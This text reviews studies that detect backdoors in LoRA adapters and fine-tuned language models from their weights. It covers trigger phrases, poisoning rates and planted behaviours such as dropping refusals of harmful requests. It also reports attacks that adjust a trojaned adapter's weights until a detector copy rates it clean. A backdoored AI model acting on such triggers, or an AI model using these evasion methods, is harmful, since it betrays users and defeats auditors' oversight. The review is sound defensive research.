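A classifier trained on LoRA adapters of rank 256 was at least 96% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA: QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training; LoRA+, which trains the adapter's two small matrices at different learning rates; and DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

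On AdaLoRA adapters, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.000, meaning every trojaned adapter scored lower than every clean one. Sun and colleagues suspect the changing rank produces a different pattern in the weights. Low rank alone can't explain the result, because the AdaLoRA adapters had rank 8 and the classifier did well on ordinary rank-8 adapters.

A classifier trained on one kind of trojan in the news adapters usually had an accuracy of 50% to 65% on the others, although its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. For example, a classifier trained on InsertSent had an AUC of 0.965 on StyleBkd adapters but classified only 64% of them correctly. The scores kept their order but shifted relative to the threshold, so a new threshold would have corrected many of these errors.

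Sun and colleagues had more success by training on three trojans at once. They used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations. They then averaged the parameters of three classifiers. On the fourth trojan, accuracy was between 90% and 95% and the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. When they trained on only two trojans and tested on Syntactic, accuracy was at most 59%.

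These tests change the trojan but not the clean adapters, because PADBench uses the same 250 for all four trojans on a dataset. Sun and colleagues did not test a classifier on a dataset absent from its training set. They would also have to retrain a classifier to use it on a base model whose matrices have a different size.

An attacker can also train against the detector, since PADBench is public. The researchers tested this by training a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusting each adapter's weights until the copy classified it as clean. With medium-sized changes, 65% of the trojaned adapters got past the real detector. Their trojans still worked 79% of the time, down from nearly 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at 97%. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must give up a lot of performance to evade detection. That was true of the strongest attacks, but this one lowered the attack success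 rate by only about a fifth.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, take the opposite approach and reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They read the updates to the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in a single layer and compute five statistics for each. If an update $\Delta W$ has the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, the statistics are:

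- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$;
- the concentration, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$;
- the entropy, $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$ with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$, which falls as the update concentrates in fewer directions;
- the kurtosis $K$ of the matrix's entries, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

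Suppose a clean fine-tune adds 2 to each diagonal entry of a 2 by 2 matrix and leaves the other entries unchanged, and a trojan adds another 4 to the upper-left entry. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries are those entries, so the trojan changes the singular values of the update from 2 and 2 to 6 and 2.

| Statistic | Clean update | Update with the trojan |
|---|---|---|
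| Largest singular value | 2 | 6 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| Concentration | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution) | 1 | 2 |

The detector is based on the idea that a trojan is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, which training may store mostly in one strong direction. Harder ordinary training would also raise the norm and the largest singular value, but it would leave the other three statistics unchanged if it scaled the whole update uniformly.

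For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families), the researchers made 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for calibration and 50 of each for testing. The clean calibration adapters came in equal numbers from eight datasets, covering instructions, arithmetic, science questions, reading comprehension, factual questions, coding and sentiment. No single PADBench group has as wide a mix of tasks. Each trojaned adapter used one of two triggers, the fragment "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and had 1%, 3% or 5% of its examples poisoned.

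The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 20 numbers and set the threshold between the highest clean score and the lowest trojaned score on validation adapters. The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for every base model.

The experiment could have been easier than real screening. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind the clean adapters, but for the trojaned ones they give only the triggers and poisoning rates. If the trojaned adapters came from fewer datasets, the detector may have been partly picking up differences between datasets instead of trojans. The clean test adapters came from only four of the eight calibration datasets, and none of those four were for coding or classification, although the paper's summary mentions both. The payload seems to have been a fixed word, "HACKED", and the TrojAI organisers had found that fixed responses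 make trojans easier to detect.

The adapters also appear to change only layer 21, whereas an ordinary adapter usually changes many layers. The researchers chose this layer because clean and trojaned adapters differed clearly there. Their combined separability score, which runs from 0 to 1 relative to the settings they tried, was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.07 at layer 9. They assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector, and such an attacker would have no reason to choose layer 9.

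No single statistic worked best for all three base models. Used alone and averaged over the projections, kurtosis had an AUC of 0.98 for Llama, while concentration was best for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on all three, which agrees with Huster and colleagues' finding that the overall size of the weights is of little use for detecting trojans. Across adapters from all three families, the base model affected the statistics more than the trojan did, so the detector needs a new labelled population of adapters for each base model.

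The paper first appeared as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, with an evaluation on 500 adapters. Only the revised version uses the 20 separate features. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier version combined the projections' updates before computing the statistics, which left five numbers per adapter. The revised paper argues that a collapsed summary would probably be less robust across base models.

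Pitzalis and colleagues retrained the five-number detector on PADBench's news adapters and found that it did no better than chance. Even when it was trained and tested on the same trojan, its AUC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. Changing the threshold wouldn't raise the AUC, so the five numbers must have contained little information about these trojans.

The rerun was not a fair replication, because the news adapters have only query and value updates and a much higher rank, and because Pitzalis and colleagues were presenting a rival detector. But an auditor would also encounter adapters that don't match the designers' settings.

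### Z-PEFT on familiar and unfamiliar trojans

Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, summarises each attention head separately. Each attention layer in the Llama 2 model has 32 heads, and each head has its own block of rows in the update. For every block, the detector records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including the norm, concentration, entropy, kurtosis and stable rank. It does this for the query update, the value update and their sum in every layer, then feeds the resulting 49,152 numbers per adapter into a logistic regression.

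The researchers call a test closed-world if the detector was trained on the same kinds of adapter as those in the test, and zero-shot if the test adapters are new in some respect. For the closed-world test, they trained one detector on a mixture of PADBench adapters for Llama 2, covering four datasets, six kinds of trojan, five adapter types and ranks from 8 to 2,048. The detector's AUC on unseen adapters from the same mixture was 0.9986.

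A shared classifier can handle several tasks if it has seen clean and trojaned adapters for each of them. But with 49,152 features and so few groups, it could have learned a separate pattern for each group. The reported 98% accuracy is somewhat optimistic because the threshold depends on the true number of trojaned adapters in the test set, which an auditor wouldn't know.

The next table shows how well detectors trained on one kind of trojan detected another, all on news adapters. Each cell gives PEFTGuard's AUC, then Z-PEFT's.

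| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.88 |
| RIPPLES | 0.67, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.78 | 0.66, 0.89 |
| Syntactic | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.96 |
| StyleBkd | 0.72, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.85, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Both detectors are almost perfect on trojans familiar from training. On unfamiliar ones, PEFTGuard averages 0.82 and Z-PEFT 0.87. Pitzalis and colleagues report the same PEFTGuard figures as Sun and colleagues, but seem to have swapped the training and test trojans when copying them. The table above pairs the figures correctly. The correction doesn't change the averages, and Z-PEFT still scores higher in eight of the twelve cases.

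When the detectors were trained on three trojans and tested on the fourth, Z-PEFT averaged 0.94 and PEFTGuard 0.84. Pitzalis and colleagues ran PEFTGuard themselves in this comparison and stopped it after 24 hours, before it had finished three passes over the data, because the 850 training adapters would have needed 3.3 tebibytes of memory. Sun and colleagues' own combination of three classifiers averaged 0.96 in the same kind of test. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is therefore its speed, since it needed only 31 minutes.

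The researchers repeated the test with the wider mixture of datasets, adapter types and ranks in the training set. The average over the four news trojans stayed at 0.94. But the mixture did not help with every unfamiliar trojan. Alpaca, one of the two instruction datasets, has a single made-up word as its trigger. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 1.00 on Alpaca adapters if it had trained on similar ones, and 0.64 if it hadn't.

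The other instruction dataset, Hard, uses a whole sentence as its trigger and provides the closest thing to a measurement of how much task diversity hurts detection. A detector trained only on Hard adapters of other ranks identified those of rank 256 with an AUC of 1.00. A detector trained on the whole mixture, which also included Hard adapters of other ranks, scored only 0.89. If both tests used the same adapters, as their settings suggest, mixing in other tasks and adapter types made a familiar trojan harder to recognise. This may be because logistic regression has to fit every group with one set of coefficients, which may not suit any of them especially well.

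Z-PEFT also failed on AdaLoRA adapters when trained only on other types, with an AUC of 0.26. Two different detectors thus tended to rank trojaned AdaLoRA adapters as less suspicious than clean ones. Both reached an AUC of 1.00 on AdaLoRA after training on it, so trojans do leave a trace in these adapters' weights, but it is reversed relative to the other types.

### The spread of update norms

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a statistic that needs no classifier. All the adapters were for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and judged whether a prompt was trying to hijack a language model. The trojan made the model call a hijacking prompt benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Every adapter was trained with the same recipe for 200 steps, and the trojaned ones had up to 50 poisoned examples in addition to the 546 clean ones. In a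 first series of adapters, the attack success rate was close to zero with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25.

For every matrix $j$ that the adapter changes, Lelle computes the norm of the update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across matrices:

$$s = \mathrm{SD}_j\left(\frac{\|\Delta W_j\|_F}{c_j}\right),$$

where $c_j$ is the adjustment. If four matrices have adjusted norms of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the spread is 0.07. If a trojan raises the last one to 1.6, the spread is 0.27. The statistic therefore measures how unevenly the fine-tune changed the model, and an ordinary task that mainly needs a few matrices could raise it too.

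On a cohort of 34 adapters, the spread separated clean from trojaned ones with an AUC of 1.000. The growth was largest in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Lelle replaced parts of a trojaned model's internal computation to find what the trojan depended on. The feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most, and the value projection hardly mattered. PADBench contains no feed-forward updates, so the PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT results don't show whether those detectors would catch a trojan stored there.

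The result did not hold on a different base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUC fell to 0.65 and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. That cohort had only 4 clean and 19 trojaned adapters, so the standard error is about 0.14 and the true AUC could be anywhere from chance to about 0.9. Some of the trojaned adapters were also trained on as few as three poisoned examples.

Lelle attributes the failure to the random seed, which changed the norms more than the poisoning did. In the score model, the run-to-run noise $\sigma$ had grown relative to the trojan's shift $\delta$. All the adapters were trained for the same task with the same recipe, so task diversity did not cause the failure, and an auditor could face it even with ideal siblings.

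On six adapters for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, the spread scored 0.56, while the average norm and three related statistics scored 1.000. A statistic unrelated to the trojan would separate six adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, at least one time in ten, and Lelle looked at several statistics, which makes a perfect score by chance more likely. This result is little help to an auditor who must choose a statistic before seeing labelled trojans.

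The threshold also depended on the rank. Within each of three ranks, the AUC was 1.000, but the threshold that suited rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle notes that an adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so an auditor can calibrate for it. That requires a separate clean population for every combination of base model and rank, which leaves fewer siblings for each comparison.

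A second detector in the same study runs the adapter on a fixed set of prefixes and looks for unusual answers. Its thresholds worked unchanged on the other two base models. It separated the first cohort perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger, and with an AUC of about 0.92 when none did.

### Reading the training objective from the weights

An adapter's weights can also reveal how and why its maker trained it, and this information can cause a detector to wrongly flag the adapter as trojaned. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied 38 adapters without triggers for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Ten were healthy adapters, trained in the ordinary way on answers that people preferred. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two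 answers, but with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Ten came from steering, which writes a direction computed from the model's activations into the weights without any training. The remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

A logistic regression on features of the updates separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones with an AUC of 1.00. But the two groups were trained with different methods, and only altered adapters were trained with DPO. The classifier may therefore have detected the training method rather than the alteration, in which case it would flag a healthy adapter trained with DPO.

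The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter is cleaner, because they had identical settings and differed only in which preferences Paul reversed. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test set had only five adapters, and random scores would separate them perfectly about one time in ten. A principal component analysis of the complete updates adds some support, since the direction in which the DPO adapters varied most (21% of the variance) matched what they had learned to prefer and was unrelated to how long they had trained.

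Paul's results therefore suggest that siblings can differ mainly in the purpose of their fine-tuning, even when they share a base model, a recipe and a collection of dialogues. An auditor has to remove this task effect before looking for a trojan.

The classifier trained on DPO adapters also failed on steering adapters, with an AUC of 0.00. It gave every steering adapter a lower score than every DPO adapter. Paul recommends calibrating a detector separately for each training method. The steering adapters did not produce coherent text, however, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would score a working attack made by another method.

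*W2T* (Han et al., 2026) reports a related result for larger collections of language and vision adapters. A network given only LoRA weights could classify an adapter's attributes and predict its performance. Because many pairs of matrices $B$ and $A$ have the same product, adapters can store the same update in different ways, and the method first removes this ambiguity.

### What a perfect score on one's own adapters is worth

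The table gives the size and variety of each population, and any difference between clean and altered adapters besides the trojan.

| Study | Clean and altered adapters | Tasks of the clean adapters | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 250 and 250 in most groups | One dataset per group | Content of the poisoned answers |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 450 and 150 per base model | Eight datasets | Possibly the datasets |
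| Pitzalis and colleagues | Many PADBench groups, pooled | Four datasets | As in PADBench |
| Lelle | 34 in all at 1.5 billion parameters, 4 and 19 at 7 billion | One dataset | Up to 50 extra examples |
| Paul | 10 and 28, none with a trigger | One collection of dialogues | Training method |

A perfect score means that the weights differ between the two groups, but the trojan may not be the cause if the groups also differ in another way. Even where the recipes match, the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in both their triggers and their answers. To separate these two effects, researchers could add clean adapters that learned the trigger phrases with normal answers, and others that learned the attacker's answers without a trigger. None of the five studies included such adapters.

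The test sets are also too small to show that false-positive rates are very low. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector flagged none of 50 clean adapters for each base model, so the true rate for each could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Paul's test sets were smaller, with two to five adapters per class.

These limits assume that the next clean adapter resembles the tested ones. The 400 clean adapters come from only eight datasets. If adapters for the same task resemble each other but differ from those for other tasks, the 400 are closer to eight observations when an auditor judges an adapter for a new task. With eight observations, the rank-based test can't give a p-value below 1/9, or 11%.

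The zero-shot experiments tested detectors on new trojans, ranks, adapter types and training methods, but no study reported false positives on clean adapters for a task the detector had never seen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could test this with the adapters they already have by leaving out one of the eight datasets at a time and refitting a logistic regression on 20 numbers.

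## Using a handful of siblings to find the trigger

The adapter detectors learn from labelled clean and trojaned models, then classify new models as one or the other. Khilar's method uses about six clean siblings and no trojaned ones, and it returns a word that should belong to the trigger. The auditor can test that word in a prompt, which isn't possible with an outlier score.

Khilar planted every trojan in the experiments, so the results can show whether the method finds a known trigger among tens of thousands of tokens. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would falsely flag fine-tunes that strangers upload.

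### From weights to a ranked list of tokens

Most of the experiments use SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, which Khilar fine-tuned to answer 171 questions about capital cities, phrased in several ways. An eighth of the training prompts begin with the trigger. Others begin with decoy phrases and still have honest answers. Most decoys share a word with the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys are "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:".

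Khilar also froze the token embeddings during fine-tuning. Embeddings are the most obvious place to look for a trigger, but here any trace of it must be in the layers above.

The method assumes that a model which learns to watch for a token must change the matrices that read that token. It measures the change in five steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the average form in which token $k$ reaches layer $l$. Call this $x_l[k]$.
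2. Subtract a clean sibling, the reference, from the suspect to get the weight difference $\Delta W$.
3. Multiply $\Delta W$ by $x_l[k]$ and measure the length of the result. This is the token's raw score.
4. Compare the raw score with the scores that the same token gets when both models are clean.
5. Return the token that stands out most.

The auditor never runs the suspect model itself. The first step takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse its results for every suspect with the same base model.

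In symbols, the raw score is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\|,$$

where $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that read the layer's input. Each layer has two such groups, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. The method scores them separately in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so every token gets ten raw scores.

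Five more clean siblings provide the standard of comparison. They form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and Khilar calculates $\sigma$ for each pair as though one member were the suspect and the other the reference. If these ten values have mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$, the standardised score is

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The reference is a fine-tuned model, not the base, so the suspect's score and the ten clean scores all measure the difference between two fine-tunes. The ten clean scores are not independent, because each sibling appears in four pairs.

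With so few siblings, some tokens will show almost no spread by chance, and dividing by a spread near zero would give them very large scores. Khilar therefore raises the smallest values of $s(k)$ to the 20th percentile for the vocabulary. The method keeps the highest of each token's ten standardised scores, because the trace of a trigger may be strong in one layer and absent from the rest. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the token with the highest remaining score.

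For "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":", the method returns "ledger", ranked first of 49,152.

Khilar suggests that an auditor could then confirm the trojan within minutes by testing the obvious completions, but that may be optimistic. Knowing one of the four tokens, but not its position, still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible strings, which would take five and a half days to test at a billion a second. To finish that quickly, the auditor needs the other tokens to rank high too, or part of the trigger to activate the trojan. The decoys make the second less likely, because they teach the model to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:".

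### Why raw scores mislead

The raw token scores of two unrelated clean siblings have a correlation of 0.78 because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in the base model's weights, which gives the same tokens high scores every time.

Suppose a common token has a raw score of 20 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 19 for it with a standard deviation of 2. The trigger token has a raw score of 6, but the clean pairs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The common token ranks first by raw score, but after standardisation it scores 0.5 and the trigger token scores 8.

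Khilar tested three trojans with both standardised and raw scores, using the same weights and layers. The standardised score found a trigger token in all three cases and the raw score in none. Khilar calls standardisation the difference between recovering a trigger and recovering nothing, but an earlier set of experiments is less clear-cut. In those, raw scores succeeded on 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but failed on all three models based on GPT-2-medium and all three based on Pythia-410m. Standardised scores worked on all four bases. An auditor can't know in advance whether raw scores will work on a given base.

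The choice of $x_l[k]$ matters too. A simpler version uses the token's embedding in every layer, although by layer 6 the model has transformed the token considerably. In a test on twelve models, some trained with their early layers frozen, the simpler version returned an exact trigger token for seven and the final version for ten. For the other two, the final version returned a capitalised form of the right word.

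### Fourteen recoveries

Khilar wrote down the final method before testing it on new triggers. It returned a trigger token in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six Qwen models, but Khilar does not count these because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

The 14 models carry six triggers, since Khilar trained each trigger with two or three random seeds. Khilar had already used the two GPT-2 triggers in the experiments that determined which layers to read, so only the four SmolLM2 triggers were new to the procedure.

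Khilar also tested whether the clean siblings must be trained on the same task as the suspect. The method recovered all six additional triggers whether the clean siblings had trained on the suspect's task or an unrelated one. This is encouraging for an auditor whose siblings were trained on a mix of tasks. Standardisation removes what all fine-tunes of the base model have in common, and much of that seems not to depend on the task.

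Words from the suspect's own task can still outrank the trigger. In an earlier version of the method, Khilar compared 17 trojaned models with a generic clean fine-tune, and the top token belonged to the trigger in 15 of them. In the other two, the top tokens were "phase", a word from a decoy, and "capital", a word from the questions about capital cities that the model had learned to answer. Task words might outrank the trigger more often in a suspect trained for a narrow specialty. Khilar's suspects all answered the same kind of question, so the experiments don't show how much more often.

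### What happens with a worse reference

Khilar measured how the ranks change as the reference gets less like the suspect. The table gives one rank for each of three models trojaned with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The twin in the first row is a clean model that started from the same seed and was trained on the same phrases with honest answers. Only that row uses standardised scores.

| Reference | Rank of "protocol" | Rank of "Zen" | Best rank of a token found only in decoys |
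|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean sibling that saw no such phrases | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |
| Base model, five strongest directions removed | 34,000, 3,400, 22 | 28,000, 2,800, 253 | 9, 2, 4 |

When the base model is the only comparison, "protocol" stays near the top but ranks first in only one of the three models, and "Zen" ranks too low to appear in any list short enough to check by hand. The comparison was even less useful on a base with 1.5 billion parameters, where "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the standardised score at that size.

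An auditor without siblings could assume that the strongest directions in the suspect's own weight difference come from ordinary fine-tuning, and subtract them. The last row shows the results of this shortcut, which lowered the trigger's rank by thousands of places for two of the three models. The trojan evidently lay partly along those directions, and an auditor needs siblings to tell which strong directions are ordinary.

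The choice of decoys makes the recoveries slightly less impressive than they look. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in the trigger and in two decoys, while every other decoy word occurs in only one phrase. A method that just picked the most common new word would also return part of the trigger.

Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation. When Khilar compared an honest twin with the base model, "protocol" ranked 107th, but it ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th for the trojaned models. But in another test, which used what Khilar calls a prefix-aware reference, the method recovered only four of six triggers, and its two wrong answers were words from decoys.

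### False alarms from a different learning rate

The same scores can be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model carries a trojan at all. Khilar flags a suspect model if its highest standardised score exceeds the highest score among held-out clean models. This rule flagged every trojaned model Khilar tested, but it also flagged two of six clean ones. Both of these clean models had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

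The likely reason is that subtracting a clean reference removes the shift shared by all fine-tunes only if the suspect and the reference have moved equally far. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes the response to some token by 8, give or take 1. Two clean siblings then differ by about 1. A clean model that was trained more gently and moved only a quarter as far changes by 2, so it differs from the reference by 6 and looks highly unusual.

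Khilar removed both false alarms by rescaling. Before comparing two fine-tunes, the improved method takes each one's weight difference from the base model and scales it to the median size among clean siblings, separately for each group of matrices. In the example, this turns the gentle model's 2 back into 8. The rescaled method flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every trojaned model in the run. Huster and colleagues normalise for the same purpose after subtracting the base model.

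The false alarms scored only 5% and 6% above the threshold, but they show that Khilar's first false-positive rate, measured on models trained with a single recipe, was too low for models trained with another. Rescaling corrects for differences in how far fine-tuning moves a model, but it would not correct for differences in direction, such as those caused by a different training objective.

### Why more siblings loosen the threshold

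Using the most extreme clean model as the threshold also makes the test more lenient as the auditor collects siblings, because an additional clean model can raise the maximum but can't lower it. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the highest of 30 and 2.5 for the highest of 99. An auditor with 99 siblings may therefore miss a weak trojan that an auditor with five would catch.

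Setting the threshold at the siblings' maximum score reduces false alarms, but the number of siblings then determines the false-positive rate, which the auditor should choose. With 99 held-out siblings, an auditor who accepts a 5% rate can set the threshold well below the maximum and flag any suspect that scores higher than at least 95 of them.

Khilar raises this objection to a different rule, which chose the layers to read. The rule ignored a group of matrices if the suspect's weight difference there was unusually small. It set the cut-off at 0.8 times the smallest ratio to the median among clean siblings. Adding a sibling could lower the cut-off but never raise it, so more clean data could only weaken the rule. The cut-off also varied between bases, from 0.77 for SmolLM2 to 0.48 for Qwen, whose clean siblings differed more from one another. Khilar abandoned the rule and now reads a fixed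 set of layers.

### Ranking tokens and certifying a screen

Five siblings can be enough to find a trigger, but they are far too few to show that a screen rarely gives false alarms. Each trojaned model tests the ranking severely, because a token picked at random from the vocabulary would be a trigger token much less than once in a thousand tries. Fourteen successes in a row can't be luck, though frequency may have contributed. A wrong answer does little harm, since the auditor can try the suggested word and move on to the next.

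Six clean models without a false alarm still leave open a false-positive rate as high as 39%. Scoring more tokens per model doesn't lower that bound, because even 49,152 tokens in one clean model give only one observation of whether a clean model sets off the alarm.

The evidence is weakest for Qwen, where Khilar had only one clean model to set the threshold. If a new clean suspect comes from the same population as that model, it has an even chance of scoring higher. The margins are also smaller on Qwen, where trojaned models scored between 1.3 and 4.5 times the threshold, compared with 2.2 to 12.3 times on SmolLM2, the base on which Khilar developed the method.

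A screen therefore needs more siblings than the ranking alone. The ranking uses five siblings as the standard of comparison and a sixth as the reference, and Khilar did not vary these numbers systematically. Setting the threshold requires a separate group, whose size depends on the false-positive rate the auditor wants to guarantee.

### Limits of the preprint

The work is a preprint by one author, and nobody else has reported repeating the experiments. All the trojans use one synthetic task and one hidden behaviour, agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Every model in the main results has at most 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar considers the effect of size the most important open question, and one adapter detector's AUC fell on a larger base model, which is a reason to worry. The method can't return a trigger made of digits or very short words, because it discards such tokens.

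Khilar also shows that the method fails against an attacker who knows the statistic and trains the model to keep it low.

Even when the method works, the trojan barely depends on the weights the method examines. When Khilar restored all of them to their base values, the attack success rate fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. The recovered token is still useful, because deleting it from prompts before they reached the model cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 across six triggers, without lowering clean accuracy.

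### A competition with five trojaned siblings

Two years earlier, contestants had used siblings to search for triggers in a contest where every sibling carried a trojan. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which took place at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They trained a different trigger into each copy by poisoning 25% of the training data. Adding the trigger to a request stopped the copy from refusing.

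Contestants submitted one trigger of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each trigger to 2,300 questions and scored the answers with a separate model that gives low scores to harmful text. They received 12 valid entries.

Both of the top teams compared the siblings' embeddings. The winners, a team called TML, reasoned that a trigger token turns up abnormally often in the poisoned data, so its embedding should move far from its starting point. For each pair of models $r$ and $s$, they computed the distance between the two embeddings of every token $i$,

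$$d_{rs}(i) = \|v_i^{r}-v_i^{s}\|_2,$$

and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. The candidates for model $r$ were the tokens on all four of its lists.

This works with trojaned siblings because their triggers differ. A token from model 2's trigger has a large distance in every comparison with model 2, but not when the contestants compare model 1 with model 3, so it drops out of model 1's candidates. If two siblings had shared a trigger, its tokens would have moved in both, probably in similar ways, and the distance between the two models could have been too small for those tokens to make the list.

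The intersection left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the first. Choosing from 62 candidates instead of all 32,001 tokens reduces the number of possible five-token triggers from about 3 × 10²² to about 900 million. TML then searched at random, replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

Kryštof Mitka, who came second, standardised the distances in each comparison as a whole, whereas Khilar standardises each token separately. Mitka then averaged each token's distance over the four other models. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase.

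The table gives the average score of the answers, where lower means more harmful.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML's trigger | Mitka's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

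Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in the last trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML used a different technique, which followed the model's gradients away from its standard refusal. The resulting trigger shared no tokens with the planted one and produced worse answers. A search can therefore break a model's refusals without finding the planted trigger.

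Comparing embeddings did much better than working without siblings. TML and Mitka, who compared embeddings, had total scores of −33.4 and −29.7, against −20.4 for the third-placed team, which did not use siblings (lower is better). But every model in the contest was known to be trojaned, so the contest could not measure false alarms. Rando and colleagues also warn that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with matching embeddings and different poisoned training sets. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that comparing embeddings fails for LoRA adapters that leave the embeddings unchanged. Khilar's method is meant for that situation, but Khilar tested it only on full fine-tunes with frozen embeddings.

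### Using only the base model

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) replaces the siblings with the public base model and a large supply of ordinary prompts. For each of the two matrices through which a layer writes its results, the method takes the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights and keeps its 20 strongest output directions. As ordinary users query the model, the method records the lowest and highest alignment between the model's internal activations and each direction. It then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside one of these ranges.

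The false-positive rate here is the share of harmless prompts that set off an alarm. For one direction, the chance that a new harmless prompt falls outside the range of $n-1$ earlier ones is at most about $2/n$, or $1/n$ for each end. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. By the same counting argument, a 1% test needs 99 siblings, but prompts are far easier to collect.

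On the five competition models, the method flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered harmful prompts, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. A simpler method that measures how much the activations differ from the base model's caught 11.5% to 97.4%. On LoRA models with five kinds of trigger, Zhong and Raghunathan's method flagged every triggered answer for four kinds and 67% for the fifth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary prompts. For full fine-tunes, the average share flagged ranged from 56% to 99%, depending on the trigger.

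The method detects a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it can protect a deployed model but can't show beforehand that a model has no trojan. Zhong and Raghunathan also state that it isn't robust against attackers who plan for it. When they analysed the suspect model's weights directly, without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

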